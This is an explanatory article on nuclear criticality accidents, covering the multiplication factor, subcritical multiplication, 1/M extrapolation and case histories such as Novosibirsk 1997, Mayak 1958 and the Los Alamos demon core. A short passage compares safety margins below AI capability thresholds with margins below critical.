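# Criticality accidents and what safe operation below a threshold shows, in nuclear plants and in AI

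## Chain reactions, critical mass and the sixty recorded accidents

A criticality accident is an unintended nuclear chain reaction. It can happen wherever people gather enough enriched uranium or plutonium in one place, such as a factory that makes reactor fuel, a plant that recovers plutonium from used fuel, or a laboratory that studies chain reactions. The reaction gives off a burst of neutrons and gamma rays that can kill a person about a metre away, often without denting the vessel. It starts only when the material reaches a threshold, and a worker without instruments can't tell a tank just below that threshold from one far below it.

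A plant in Novosibirsk, Siberia, etched fuel rods in chemical baths and pumped the used solution into two receiver vessels on the ground floor. McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues (2000) report up to 300 transfers a year in *A Review of Criticality Accidents 2000 Revision*. On 15 May 1997 an operator ran the pump for about 15 minutes, and at 10:55 the criticality alarm sounded. Uranium had been settling in the vessels for many years, and that morning it sustained a chain reaction.

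Every earlier transfer had gone safely. Each may have been evidence of a wide margin, or it may have shown only that the threshold was somewhere above that day's contents. The margin is the distance between a system's present state and its threshold, so judging how wide it was requires knowing what sets the threshold.

### Fission and the multiplication factor

Fission is the splitting of a heavy nucleus, such as uranium-235 or plutonium-239, usually after it absorbs a neutron. Each fission releases energy and, on average, about 2.5 neutrons. Some escape through the surface of the material, nuclei absorb others without splitting, and the rest cause further fissions. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another fission.

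If k is 0.9, a thousand fissions lead to 900, then 810, then 729, and the chain eventually dies out. Such a system is subcritical. At k = 1 each generation replaces itself, and the system is critical. At k = 1.1 a thousand fissions lead to 1,100 and then 1,210, and the system is supercritical. The critical mass is the amount of material that brings k to 1 under given conditions.

How fast a supercritical system grows depends on the time between generations. A neutron lives for roughly a ten-thousandth of a second in a water solution and a hundred-millionth of a second in solid metal. If all neutrons appeared at the instant of fission, a k even half a per cent above 1 would multiply the power many times over within a second. But about 7 in every 1,000 neutrons from uranium-235 are delayed neutrons, which arrive seconds to minutes later from the decay of fission fragments. The rest are called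 prompt neutrons. While k is between 1 and about 1.007, the chain reaction cannot grow without the delayed neutrons, so their delay limits how fast the power rises. Above about 1.007, the prompt neutrons alone can sustain the reaction. The system is then prompt critical, and its power can rise within a fraction of a second.

Reactivity measures how far a system is from critical. It equals 1 − 1/k, so it is zero at critical, negative below and positive above. Engineers measure it in dollars. One dollar is the gap between critical and prompt critical, and a cent is a hundredth of that. A uranium vessel with k = 0.95 is roughly seven and a half dollars below critical.

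The Novosibirsk vessels went critical six times, and the first three excursions (an excursion is the burst of fission power that follows when a system goes supercritical) show how the speed of the power rise depends on reactivity, measured in cents. McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that the first reached 67 cents, with power doubling every 1.5 seconds. The second reached 9 cents and doubled every 77 seconds, and the third reached 5 cents and doubled every 147 seconds. Above one dollar, the threshold for prompt criticality, power grows much faster. At Los Alamos in December 1949, an operator pulled two control rods out of a small research reactor together and took it about 3 cents beyond prompt critical, where the power grew by a factor of 2.7 every 0.16 seconds.

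A dollar of reactivity, the difference between critical and prompt critical, can correspond to a very small physical change. In 1956 a team at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was filling a wide, shallow tank with uranium solution. At a depth of about 130 millimetres, one more millimetre was enough to take the solution from critical to prompt critical.

A given amount of uranium has no fixed k, so it can be safe in one vessel and lethal in another. The accidents in the review include an example of each factor that changes k.

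| What changes | Why k moves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | A larger body has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share of neutrons escapes | A vessel at Mayak, in the Urals, had a limit of 500 g of plutonium and held about 840 g when it went critical in 1953 |
| Enrichment (the share of uranium-235) | More of the nuclei that neutrons meet can split | The JCO plant at Tokaimura, Japan, set different mass limits for different enrichments: 2.4 kg of uranium for the range from 16 to 20% |
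| Concentration | Fissile nuclei sit closer together | At Novosibirsk, uranium particles sinking to the bottom of the vessels raised the reactivity |
| Shape | Flat or narrow bodies leak more neutrons than round ones | A pool of solution at Mayak in 1958, 0.18 times as deep as it was wide, needed about four times the uranium of a critical sphere |
| Water in the mixture | Hydrogen slows neutrons, and slow neutrons cause fission more readily | At Moscow's Kurchatov Institute in 1971 it took 1,790 fuel rods to reach critical at a spacing of 7.2 mm, and 260 at 14.4 mm, with more water between them |
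| Reflectors | Surrounding material sends escaping neutrons back | A 6.2 kg plutonium sphere at Los Alamos went critical in 1945 amid tungsten-carbide blocks |
| Absorbers | Some materials capture neutrons without fission | At Oak Ridge in 1954 a cadmium-clad cylinder came loose inside a tank and tipped aside, and the solution shot past prompt critical |
| Neighbouring vessels | Neutrons that leak from one vessel enter the next | Mayak's rules required three vessels in a row of seven to stay empty |

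Water is the factor that most often surprises newcomers, since adding it makes things safer in ordinary industry. The review's rough reconstructions show how much water can lower the critical mass. The estimated critical mass of an equivalent sphere was about 9 kg in the one plant accident with plutonium metal, compared with about 0.7 to 1.4 kg in the accidents with plutonium solutions.

Engineers prefer to control k through the shape of a vessel, because shape needs no supervision. A vessel has favourable geometry when it is too narrow or thin for its intended contents to become critical. But McLaughlin and colleagues point out that enough favourable vessels close together can always be made critical, and that a vessel can fail.

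The first plants ran before anyone had most of these numbers. Hugh Paxton, a veteran of the Los Alamos experiments, describes this period in a training manual, Schlesser's *Nuclear Criticality Safety* (1992). Fission was discovered in January 1939, and the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, was operating six years later. Its designers had no critical experiments to guide them, because those experiments needed the materials that the plants would produce. By Paxton's account, generous design allowed cautious operation in the meantime. Hanford's early safety therefore owed more to the margin its designers had left than to knowledge of where the limit was.

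### How an excursion stops, and starts again

A nuclear weapon has to drive its material far beyond prompt critical and hold it together while the fissions multiply. Nothing in a process tank does either, and the first heat of the reaction counteracts both.

An excursion of 10¹⁷ fissions, a fairly typical size, releases only about 3 megajoules of energy, enough to warm 45 litres of water by some 17 °C. But it delivers some 200 gray at a distance of one foot, according to the NCSD Education Committee's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020), a fact sheet from the American Nuclear Society's criticality safety division. An estimated 6 to 10 gray-equivalent killed one of the operators at Tokaimura in 1999. Everyone killed in plant accidents was within about a metre of the vessel, and everyone seriously injured was within about five metres. Equipment was hardly damaged. The worst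 physical effect on record, according to the fact sheet's 2006 edition, is that a 1,000-litre steel tank moved about 10 millimetres.

That mildness is typical of accidents with liquids in plants. Among the accidents in reactors and critical experiments, the review's table lists the damage as severe in nine cases. One of these, at a small army reactor in Idaho in 1961, killed three people.

The simplest description of how an excursion limits itself treats the loss of reactivity as proportional to the energy released so far:

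Δk(t) = Δk₀ − b·E(t)

Here Δk₀ is the sudden excess that started the excursion, E(t) is the fission energy released by time t, and b is a constant that expresses how strongly the system reacts to its own heat. Suppose the system jumps beyond prompt critical by Δkₚ. The power peaks when the energy released has cancelled that excess, at E = Δkₚ/b. The neutrons already present then release about as much energy again while the chain dies down, so the total is about 2Δkₚ/b, and the system ends about as far below prompt critical as it began above. The neutron lifetime affects only how quickly this happens, not the total energy released.

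The formula suits small metal assemblies a few cents past prompt critical, where expansion of the hot metal stops the reaction. Solutions are more complicated because delayed neutrons affect the burst and a second mechanism helps to stop it. Experiments with KEWB, a pair of small American solution reactors, showed that warming removed about 2 cents of reactivity per degree, which accounted for the gentler bursts but not the violent ones. In the violent bursts, fission fragments broke up water molecules and left tiny gas bubbles at pressures of 10 to 1,000 atmospheres. The bubbles push the liquid apart, so more neutrons escape and k falls below 1.

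Then the bubbles merge, rise and leave. The liquid contracts and cools, and if nothing else has changed, the conditions that started the reaction return. In the French CRAC and SILENE experiments, which ran deliberate excursions in tanks of uranium solution, the first spike produced about 10¹⁵ fissions per litre except in very fast excursions. Smaller spikes followed every 10 to 20 seconds before the power settled to a near-constant level. The first spike can produce a small share of the total fissions, as in a waste tank in Idaho in 1959, where it produced about one four-hundredth.

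At Novosibirsk the alarms came hours apart. After the first, the staff pumped in a boric acid solution, since boron absorbs neutrons, and nearly filled both vessels. The alarm sounded again at 18:50 and 22:05, and at 02:27, 07:10 and 13:00 the next day. The reaction stopped only after the staff began circulating a strong lithium chloride solution through the vessels at 14:00. The Tokaimura reaction lasted nearly twenty hours, and the NCSD Education Committee describes one in an experimental facility that lasted more than six days. A quiet spell after a burst is thus weak evidence that the danger has passed. In one plant accident, someone went back in without authorization and without understanding the hazard, acted on impulse, and a person died as a result.

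### The Los Alamos record

Most of what is known about these accidents as a group comes from the Los Alamos review, LA-13638. American and Russian criticality specialists wrote it together. For the Russian cases, they drew on original notes and long interviews with people who had first-hand knowledge. The review describes sixty accidents and groups them by what the people involved were trying to do.

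Twenty-two of the sixty accidents happened in process plants, where workers handle fissile material that is never supposed to become critical. These workers are usually not physicists and may stand at arm's length from the vessel. Thirteen of the accidents took place in Russia, seven in the United States and one each in Britain and Japan. Twenty-one involved solutions or slurries, and one involved metal ingots. None involved powders, and none occurred in storage or transport. Eighteen happened in occupied rooms without shielding. Nine people died, and three survivors lost limbs.

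Liquids are so common in these accidents for several reasons. Water lowers the mass of plutonium or uranium needed to reach criticality, and a liquid takes the shape of whatever it enters. Its concentration can change, and the plutonium or uranium in it can pass from a watery layer into an oily one. The American Nuclear Society's *ANS hosts webinar on criticality safety standards* (2026) summarizes a talk in which Douglas Bowen, who directs the criticality safety programme at Oak Ridge, said that liquids leak out of a safe, skinny tank into something larger.

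The other thirty-eight accidents happened in research reactors and critical experiments, where teams deliberately approach or reach the critical state to measure it. Five occurred in working reactors and thirty-three in facilities built to study the assemblies themselves. The people involved were mostly experts, and shielding or distance usually protected them, but twelve died, more than in the plants.

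The totals have changed partly because older accidents were added. The previous edition, from 1989, described eight plant accidents. The 2000 edition added thirteen from Russia, which nobody outside the country had been able to study properly, and the one at Tokaimura, which happened just as the book was going to press. The 1989 list included no Soviet plant accidents, although twelve had already happened. The review claims to be complete only to the best of its compilers' knowledge, and for plants only in four countries.

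It also leaves out large power reactors, and so excludes the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, in which a runaway chain reaction destroyed the reactor. A 2014 University of Nevada report lists seven more accidents from before 2000, bringing the total to 67: five in Soviet submarine reactors during refuelling or maintenance, and two in Japanese commercial reactors that came to light only in 2007.

No confirmed accident since 1999 has been added to either list. The NCSD Education Committee gave 1999 as the date of the last reported accident worldwide, and in March 2026 the American Nuclear Society still counted twenty-two in plants, with Tokaimura the latest. On 3 December 2026 something went wrong during scheduled work at a production site of VNIIEF, the Russian nuclear centre whose laboratories at Sarov account for three of the review's experimental accidents. The centre's statement, reported in Reuters'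 *Russian nuclear research centre reports serious incident, no risk to the public* (2026), mentioned "serious consequences" but did not describe the incident, and there is no ground yet for counting it as a criticality accident.

Companies that build AI systems face a similar question. Several have named capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the risk changes in kind or at which the company has promised stronger safeguards, and they run systems that they judge to be below them. Such a system may handle millions of requests without a disaster, but we cannot tell from that record, any more than from the transfers at Novosibirsk, whether the margin is wide or narrow. The parallel is weaker in one respect, because a physicist can define k for a tank and calculate it before anything goes wrong, while AI researchers have no agreed equivalent. The nearest candidate is r, a measure of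 feedback strength in models of AI research done by AI. When r is above 1, each improvement comes faster than the last. How far the nuclear experience applies to AI depends a good deal on whether real AI development contains anything like r, and on whether anyone could measure how far it is from 1.

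## Calculation: what a system just below critical looks like

A tank of uranium solution always holds a few stray neutrons. Uranium nuclei occasionally split on their own, and alpha particles from the uranium knock neutrons out of the oxygen in the water. While k is below 1, each stray neutron starts a chain that dies out. The chains get longer as k rises, and a short sum gives their average length.

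### The neutron level

Put one neutron into a system with multiplication factor k. On average it leads to k neutrons in the next generation, k² in the one after, and so on. Counting the original neutron, the total is

M = 1 + k + k² + k³ + …

Multiplying both sides by k gives kM = k + k² + k³ + …, which is the same series without its first term. Subtracting leaves M − kM = 1, so

M = 1/(1 − k)

Subcritical multiplication, M, is the factor by which a system amplifies the neutrons from a source. The derivation holds only for k below 1, where the terms shrink. At k = 1 every term is 1, and the total grows as long as the chain continues.

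The last column of the table assumes 100 stray neutrons a second, which McLaughlin and colleagues estimated for a vessel of highly enriched uranium solution at Mayak in 1958.

| k | M | Distance below critical, for uranium | Fissions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | about 143 dollars | 40 |
| 0.9 | 10 | about 16 dollars | 360 |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 1.4 dollars | 4,000 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | about 14 cents | 40,000 |

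The formula is a slight simplification. It treats every stray neutron as if it started where the fissions happen, but one that starts near the wall often escapes and leaves a shorter chain. The formula also gives only the level at which the system finally settles. At k = 0.99, prompt neutrons alone bring M to about 59, and delayed neutrons supply the rest of the rise to 100 over seconds to minutes. A counter read too soon after a change will therefore make the system seem further from critical than it is.

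In ordinary plant work the neutron level changes little. The training manual that Schlesser edited gives k as 0.1 to 0.8 for such work, and M rises only from 1.1 to 5 over that range. When k goes from 0.99 to 0.999, a change nearly eighty times smaller, M rises from 100 to 1,000. The neutron level is therefore a sensitive guide to k only near the threshold.

### Harm to workers

A burst of 10¹⁷ fissions delivers some 200 gray at one foot. If a worker stands that close for an eight-hour shift to a tank at k = 0.999 with 100 stray neutrons a second, the tank produces a little over a billion fissions in that time. Scaled from the burst, the worker's dose is about two millionths of a gray. At that rate the tank would take some 80,000 years to match the burst. The Russian laboratory at Sarov used a much stronger source, about ten million neutrons a second, for an experiment in 1953. Even that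 source, amplified a thousandfold, would take around 200 hours to deliver the 6 gray that can kill.

So a plant that runs a thousand shifts at k = 0.5 and a plant that runs a thousand at k = 0.999 both have clean accident records. With equal neutron sources, counters beside the two tanks would differ by a factor of 500. The margin below critical can therefore be estimated from neutron counts, if someone takes them, but not from the accident record, which is why experimenters plot 1/M.

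Los Alamos came close to this situation in February 1951. A team brought two large pieces of enriched uranium metal close together under water until M reached 65.5, which corresponds to a k of about 0.985, without incident. The safety mechanism then lifted one piece out, and the water it pushed aside swung the two closer together. They became prompt critical and produced about 10¹⁷ fissions. The crew was working by remote control, and nobody received a dose.

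Harm jumps once k exceeds 1, but the size of the jump depends on how far the system overshoots and who is standing nearby. In 1970, about 10¹⁵ fissions occurred in a vessel at Windscale in England. The 1959 accident in the Idaho waste tank produced forty thousand times as many, but thick shielding kept the burst itself from hurting anyone.

When stray neutrons are scarce, a system can pass critical without the neutron count showing it at first, because any single chain may die out by chance before a lasting one begins. In February 1954 the operators of Lady Godiva, a bare uranium sphere at Los Alamos built to give short bursts, brought it to about 70 cents above critical. Apparently someone then added more reactivity by mistake before a lasting chain had begun, and the burst was about six times the usual size. The French CRAC experiments with solutions showed the same effect: the first spike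 was larger when the tank had no neutron source to start the reaction promptly. McLaughlin and colleagues therefore suggest putting a fairly strong source inside any tank of unfavourable shape that a plant can't do without and that normally receives only weak solution.

### The speed of a burst

Once a system is past prompt critical, its power grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, in a time

T = l / (k − kₚ)

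where l is the neutron lifetime and kₚ is the value of k at prompt critical, about 1.007 for uranium. With the lifetime of solid metal, 10⁻⁸ seconds, and an excess of 0.0002, T is 50 microseconds. A solution has a lifetime nearer 10⁻⁴ seconds, so the same excess gives half a second.

| Excess over prompt critical | In cents | T in metal | T in solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 3 | 50 microseconds | 0.5 seconds |
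| 0.001 | 14 | 10 microseconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 0.007 | 100 | 1.4 microseconds | 14 milliseconds |

A billionfold rise takes about 21 of these steps. At the smallest excess in the table, they together take a thousandth of a second in metal and about ten seconds in solution.

The metal column agrees well with measurement. In May 1965 a burst reactor at the White Sands range in New Mexico accidentally went 15 cents past prompt critical, and its instruments recorded a T of 9.2 microseconds. The theory also predicts a burst lasting about 3.5 times T, or 32 microseconds, and the actual burst lasted 28. The solution column overestimates T near the threshold, where delayed neutrons still speed up the rise in power. The Los Alamos reactor that went 3 cents past prompt critical in 1949 had a T of 0.16 seconds, about a third of what the formula gives.

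The longer lifetime in solution does not help an operator much, because the useful warning comes while k is still climbing towards 1, and its length depends on how fast k is rising. At the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, in June 1958, uranium solution and then water drained into a drum that was meant to receive only water. The reactivity was rising by an estimated 17 cents a second when the drum went critical. At that rate a system takes about eight seconds to get from k = 0.99 to critical and six more to reach prompt critical. Someone watching a counter might have shut a valve in that time. In a tank of plutonium solution at Los Alamos six months later, the reactivity rose by about 5 dollars a second, and the whole approach to critical took about one second.

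### The same mass in another shape

In the Los Alamos tank, the liquid changed shape, which changed the share of neutrons that escaped. McLaughlin and colleagues print a curve, based on experiments with highly enriched uranium solution, of how much more material a cylinder needs than a sphere to become critical. They used the values below in studying particular accidents.

| Height divided by diameter | Critical mass, compared with a sphere |
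|---|---|
| 0.18 | 4.2 times |
| 0.22 | about 3 times |
| 0.42 | 1.4 times |
| 0.70 | 1.1 times |
| 1.75 | 1.4 times |

The curve is nearly flat for squat cylinders and very steep for shallow pools. A shallow pool can therefore hold several times the mass that would be critical in a bucket, but it is safe only while it stays shallow.

The Mayak vessel was in that state in January 1958. A team had finished a critical experiment and begun to drain the solution into narrow bottles, as the procedure required. They judged what was left to be well below critical, and to save time three of them unbolted the vessel and lifted it to pour the rest out by hand. It held roughly 22 kg of uranium-235 in 58 litres, a pool 75 cm across and about 13 cm deep. In a vessel 49 cm across, the same liquid would stand about 31 cm deep, and in that shape about 6 kg of uranium-235 would be enough for criticality.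 The liquid shifted as they moved it, their bodies reflected neutrons back into it, and it went past prompt critical. Solution hit the ceiling five metres up. All three died within six days, and a colleague two and a half metres away later lost her sight.

In December 1958, a tank at Los Alamos held a layer of organic liquid, containing about 3 kg of plutonium, floating on a watery one. The organic layer was 203 millimetres thick and would have been critical at 210. McLaughlin and colleagues estimated that it was perhaps 5 dollars below critical. About 2 in every 1,000 neutrons from plutonium fission are delayed, fewer than for uranium, so 5 dollars below critical would make k about 0.99 and M something like 100. When the operator switched on the stirrer, the blades pushed liquid up the walls and thickened the middle of the layer. Within about a second it was past prompt critical, though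 no plutonium had entered or left the tank. About two seconds later, the stirrer had mixed the two layers into a solution too dilute to go critical in any quantity. The operator, who was looking in through a sight glass, died 36 hours afterwards.

A slab of solution below a certain thickness can't go critical however wide it is, and a pipe of solution below a certain diameter can't however long it is. Favourable geometry relies on these two limits, and a leak can defeat it by letting solution collect in a wider container. Roy Reider, a safety engineer whose 1973 lecture appears in Schlesser's manual, described a uranium plant that moved its solutions through pipes of safe diameter. A supervisor there found that an employee had put a pail under a leaking joint, and posted a rule that leaks must drip on the floor.

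### What the calculations covered

Measured critical masses and simple arithmetic explain nearly all of the plant accidents. McLaughlin and colleagues attribute none of the twenty-two to a criticality analyst's faulty calculation, and they found no new physical phenomenon in any of them. To check the accident reports for 21 of the 22, they took the reported mass, volume and shape, used the shape curve or a similar approximation to convert the mass to that of an equivalent sphere, and compared the result with known critical masses at the same concentration. The description of the Novosibirsk accident had too little detail for this check.

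Eighteen of the 21 accidents agreed credibly with the curves. The three doubtful ones were at Mayak in 1953 and 1960 and at Tomsk in 1961, where the reported masses were smaller than the curves required. Neutrons reflected from nearby objects would account for the two at Mayak, and the Tomsk mass was very uncertain. For the 1953 accident, the plant's own investigators separately worked out by experiment and calculation that the vessel needed 825 g of plutonium to go critical, and their best estimate of what it had held was 848 g, give or take 45 g.

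This test is loose because it treats each vessel's contents as a uniform mixture of metal and water and ignores the vessel walls. Some of the 18 were off by as much as the doubtful ones, in the other direction. *Systematics of Reconstructed Process Facility Criticality Accidents* (1999), a conference paper on the 21 plant accidents before Tokaimura, used hand calculations and likewise found the reports credible, but too sparse for detailed modelling. The agreement is good enough to rule out a large gap in the physics, but not a modest error in any one plant's figures.

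Reider went further and held that no mishap had ever shown a shortage of criticality data. He was speaking before the Soviet plant accidents were known abroad, and Mayak is a partial counterexample. Until 1957 its engineers had to estimate critical sizes by calculation because Russia had no directly applicable measurements. The experiments that ended in the January 1958 accident were their attempt to make those measurements.

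Calculations have also been wrong outside the plants. At Los Alamos in April 1952, two people independently made a computational error about a stack of uranium metal plates, and their crew assembled eleven plates by remote control. The rules required a plot of the earlier measurements, which would have shown that eleven was too many, but nobody had drawn it.

The more common failure was to calculate one arrangement and then run another. In February 1971, a team at the Kurchatov Institute had calculated a new reactor core with an iron reflector, but the reflector in place was beryllium. Replacing iron with beryllium had raised reactivity by only 0.8% in the previous core, so the supervisor saw no need to calculate again, and he started pumping in water without waiting for the control operator. But the new core's outermost row, next to the reflector, held fuel without any absorber, and there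 the replacement raised reactivity by about 10%. The core went critical some fifty times before someone cut the electricity to the pump. Two people received about 1,500 rem to their feet.

Analysts at the Idaho fuel-reprocessing plant recognized in their 1974 safety analysis that uranium could build up in an extraction column if one of its feed solutions, aluminium nitrate, became too dilute. But they assumed this would happen only if the feed also stopped. In October 1978 the diluted feed kept flowing, and the column accumulated about 10 kg of uranium, when it normally held less than 1 kg. McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that the evaluation concentrated too much on the physics of staying subcritical and too little on what could go wrong.

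The designers at Novosibirsk had calculated that their two receiver vessels would need more than 100 kg of uranium-235 to go critical. After the accident in 1997, the staff recovered about 17 kg. The designers had assumed the vessels were 100 millimetres thick inside, but investigators found that the walls had bulged, increasing the internal thickness to an average of about 117 millimetres where the uranium lay, and to 132 in places.

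## Critical experiments: neutron counts as a warning, and the demon core deaths

The Novosibirsk designers based their calculations on a flat vessel, but the one used in the plant had bulged. A critical experiment avoids that kind of mistake because the experimenters bring the real material, in its real container, towards the critical state and measure how close it is. They need a neutron source, a counter and graph paper.

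### The 1/M plot

Since M equals 1/(1 − k), its reciprocal 1/M equals 1 − k, which falls to zero at the critical state. Experimenters can therefore plot 1/M and extend the graph to zero to estimate where the assembly will become critical.

The crew first sets up the neutron source without any fissile material and counts neutrons for a fixed time. They add a first portion of material, wait for the neutron level to settle, and count again. The first count divided by the new one is 1/M. After each further portion, they plot 1/M against mass, draw a straight line through the last two points, and take the mass where the line reaches zero as their estimate of the critical mass. They then add no more than a set fraction, commonly half, of the difference between that estimate and the mass already in place.

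The numbers in this example are invented. The source alone gives 1,000 counts a minute, and the true critical mass, which the crew does not know, is 40 kg.

| Uranium in place (kg) | Counts per minute | 1/M | Estimated critical mass (kg) | Half the remaining distance (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | | |
| 10 | 1,610 | 0.621 | 26.4 | 8.2 |
| 18 | 2,335 | 0.428 | 35.8 | 8.9 |
| 26 | 3,840 | 0.260 | 38.4 | 6.2 |
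| 32 | 6,915 | 0.145 | 39.5 | 3.7 |
| 35.5 | 12,480 | 0.080 | 39.8 | 2.2 |
| 37.5 | 22,640 | 0.044 | 40.0 | 1.2 |

The first estimate is off by more than 13 kg and the fourth by half a kilogram. The estimates improve because the line has to be extended a shorter distance each time. The decision to add the first 10 kg has to rest on calculation or earlier experiments, because there is no line yet to extend.

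In this example the early estimates are too low, which is the safe direction, but only because the curve happens to fall steeply at first and then flatten. Suppose instead that 1/M is 0.94 at 10 kg and 0.75 at 20 kg. The line now points to a critical mass of about 60 kg, so the rule of half allows another 20 kg. If the curve steepens enough, 40 kg could be exactly critical. A very thin layer of solution in a wide tank behaves like this, because each added millimetre has more effect than the one before. The crew can see a warning sign, because their estimate falls between steps, whereas in the table it rises. They should then take smaller steps than the rule allows.

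The method also works only if someone plots the data. The Los Alamos crew that skipped the plot in April 1952 already had measurements at nine and ten plates, which were enough to draw a line.

Neutron counts can also be unreliable when a crew moves too quickly. At Hanford in November 1951, a crew working by remote control was bringing plutonium solution in an aluminium sphere towards criticality. They withdrew a neutron-absorbing cadmium rod in steps but left too little time between them. The sphere was 93% full when the solution produced 8 × 10¹⁶ fissions.

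In October 1958, at Vinca in Yugoslavia, a crew wanted to irradiate some metal foils strongly while staying subcritical, so they raised the level of heavy water around natural-uranium rods a little at a time. After the last step two counters climbed and levelled off, as they had before and as they would in a subcritical system. A third behaved erratically, and the crew disconnected it. The steady readings misled the crew, because both counters had reached the top of their range while the power went on rising. Five to eight minutes later one of the experimenters smelled ozone, and the crew stopped the reaction with the safety rods. McLaughlin and colleagues give doses of 205 to 433 rem for the six people present, one of whom died. (The rem weights each kind of radiation by the harm it does, and a few hundred received at once can kill.)

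### Two deaths with one plutonium sphere

Los Alamos did its wartime experiments by hand. *What Has Happened to the Survivors of the Early Los Alamos Nuclear Accidents?* (Hempelmann, Lushbaugh and Voelz, 1979) explains that the physicists fully understood the danger, but they had no remote-control mechanism they trusted and feared that if one failed it might cause a small nuclear explosion. They judged that a careful operator could stand next to the assembly and receive very little radiation. Hundreds of experiments went as they expected.

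One experiment had already gone wrong on 6 June 1945. A crew stacked 35.4 kg of uranium cubes in a polyethylene box, put the box in a tank and began letting in water. The assembly went critical before the water covered the box, apparently because the box leaked and water seeped between the cubes. Later calculations showed that water in gaps of 0.5 to 1 mm would raise k by 0.02 to 0.04. The assembly had no fast shutdown, and the inlet and drain valves were about 4.5 metres apart. Bringing it back below critical took five or ten seconds, and in that time it released more fissions than either of the fatal accidents that followed. Three people received doses, the largest 66 rep, an old unit close to the rad (a hundredth of a gray).

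Both accidents involved the same nickel-coated plutonium sphere, about nine centimetres across and weighing 6.2 kg, which later became known as the demon core. It was subcritical on its own, and the experimenters wanted to know how much reflecting material around it would make it critical.

On 21 August 1945, two experiments with tungsten carbide reflecting bricks went well during the day, and another was planned for the next morning. The physicist Harry Daghlian started it at 9:55 that night instead. The only other person in the laboratory was a guard, who sat reading a newspaper three or four metres away. Daghlian had built four layers of 4.4 kg bricks around the sphere and was moving the last brick of the fifth over the top when the neutron counters showed that adding it would make the assembly supercritical. He drew his hand back, but the brick slipped and fell onto the centre of the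 pile. A flash of blue light lit up the guard's newspaper from behind him. Daghlian pushed the brick off and took the stack apart by hand.

McLaughlin and colleagues put the burst at about 10¹⁶ fissions, Daghlian's dose at 510 rem and the guard's at roughly 50. Daghlian died 28 days later according to their review, or 24 days later according to Hempelmann, Lushbaugh and Voelz.

Nine months after that accident, on 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin was handing over his work to his successor, Alvin Graves, before leaving for the bomb tests at Bikini. He had no experiment scheduled but decided a demonstration would be the best way to teach Graves, although six other people were in the room. The reflector this time was a pair of beryllium half-shells, the lower one 330 millimetres across and the upper one 229. Earlier work had shown that closing these shells around the sphere would make it critical, so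 Slotin knew he must not let them close. He began with the upper shell resting on aluminium spacers 25 millimetres thick. Then he took the spacers out, let one edge of the upper shell touch the lower one, and held up the opposite edge with the tip of a screwdriver, with his left thumb in a hole at the top of the shell. He was working the screwdriver outwards when it slipped and the shell dropped.

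The burst produced about 3 × 10¹⁵ fissions, a third of the number in Daghlian's accident. Slotin threw the shell to the floor at once, but he died nine days later. Later accounts hold that he had done the same demonstration nearly a dozen times, and that the physicist Enrico Fermi had told him and others they would be dead within a year if they continued. Fermi's remark is hearsay, but Daghlian had already died after an accident with the same sphere.

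Neutrons make some of the sodium in blood radioactive. In *Revised Dose Estimates for the Criticality Excursion at Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory*, Hankins and Hansen (1968) used measurements of that sodium to estimate the dose each person in the room had received.

| Distance from the sphere | Dose (rad) |
|---|---|
| 0.4 m (Slotin, at the abdomen) | 1,100 |
| 1 m (Graves) | 183 |
| 1.5 m | 85 |
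| 1.8 m | 56 |
| 2.4 m | 22 |
| 5 m (two people) | 9.7 and 7.6 |

The eighth person's position is uncertain, and estimates of that person's dose range from about 9 to 22 rad. Graves had stood side-on, close to Slotin, and took six months to recover from his weakness. The review gives higher figures of 2,100 rem for Slotin and 37 to 360 rem for the others.

McLaughlin and colleagues describe Daghlian's assembly as superprompt critical, which means beyond prompt critical. They give an excess reactivity of up to 15 cents for his accident and about 10 cents for Slotin's, but don't say whether they count from ordinary or prompt critical. In the review's first edition, from 1967, William Stratton wrote that the sphere's excess "over prompt critical" was at most 10 or 12 cents. The speed of the bursts also supports counting from prompt critical. An excess of 9 cents over ordinary critical, as in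 the second Novosibirsk excursion, raises the power far too slowly to make 10¹⁵ fissions in the second or so before a man could knock a reflector away. Counted from ordinary critical, the review's figures are therefore about 1.15 dollars for Daghlian's accident and 1.10 dollars for Slotin's, and k was about 1.002.

These figures are estimates that fit the evidence, not measurements. Stratton took his upper limit from the nickel coating, which a stronger burst would have broken. He then showed that 10 cents and 0.8 seconds would account for the fissions in Daghlian's accident, and 1 cent and 0.28 seconds for those in Slotin's. He added that other combinations would also fit. The 2000 edition allows for a duration of several seconds in Daghlian's accident and perhaps less than half a second in Slotin's. On 2 October 1945 the laboratory repeated the first accident to find out Daghlian's dose.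 That run reached only 60 cents above ordinary critical, short of prompt critical, but still produced 6 × 10¹⁵ fissions. The number of fissions alone is therefore not enough to prove that the sphere passed prompt critical, and Hempelmann, Lushbaugh and Voelz write only that it is believed to have done so.

The neutron measurements were accurate in both cases. Daghlian's counters warned him before he let go of the brick, and Slotin was using shells whose effect he knew. Each man could tell how close the sphere was to critical, but neutron counts could not measure how firmly he was holding a brick or a screwdriver. The hundreds of earlier successes were no guide to that either, since each had depended on a hand not slipping. Spacers left between the shells would have kept the gap open even when Slotin's hand slipped.

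### Sound measurements, followed by a movement

Some crews measured a comfortable margin, finished the experiment, and then had an accident while clearing up. Three experimenters died at Mayak in January 1958 after lifting a vessel whose contents were subcritical as a shallow pool but became critical in a deeper shape. They specialised in measuring such margins. The plant had set up their experiment after an accident in April 1957 killed an operator. The experimenters had run it for two months from behind a water-filled shield half a metre thick, with a neutron source inside the vessel and a counter beneath it, and had plotted 1/M.

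That day's experiment also ended safely, and the crew were right that the solution left in the vessel was far below critical while it stood on its stand. Before lifting the vessel, they removed the neutron source and its tube, so they could no longer take useful measurements. With so few stray neutrons left, the chain reaction probably started late, which made the burst larger. The three men received about 6,000 rad each. The plant dismantled the apparatus and ended the programme.

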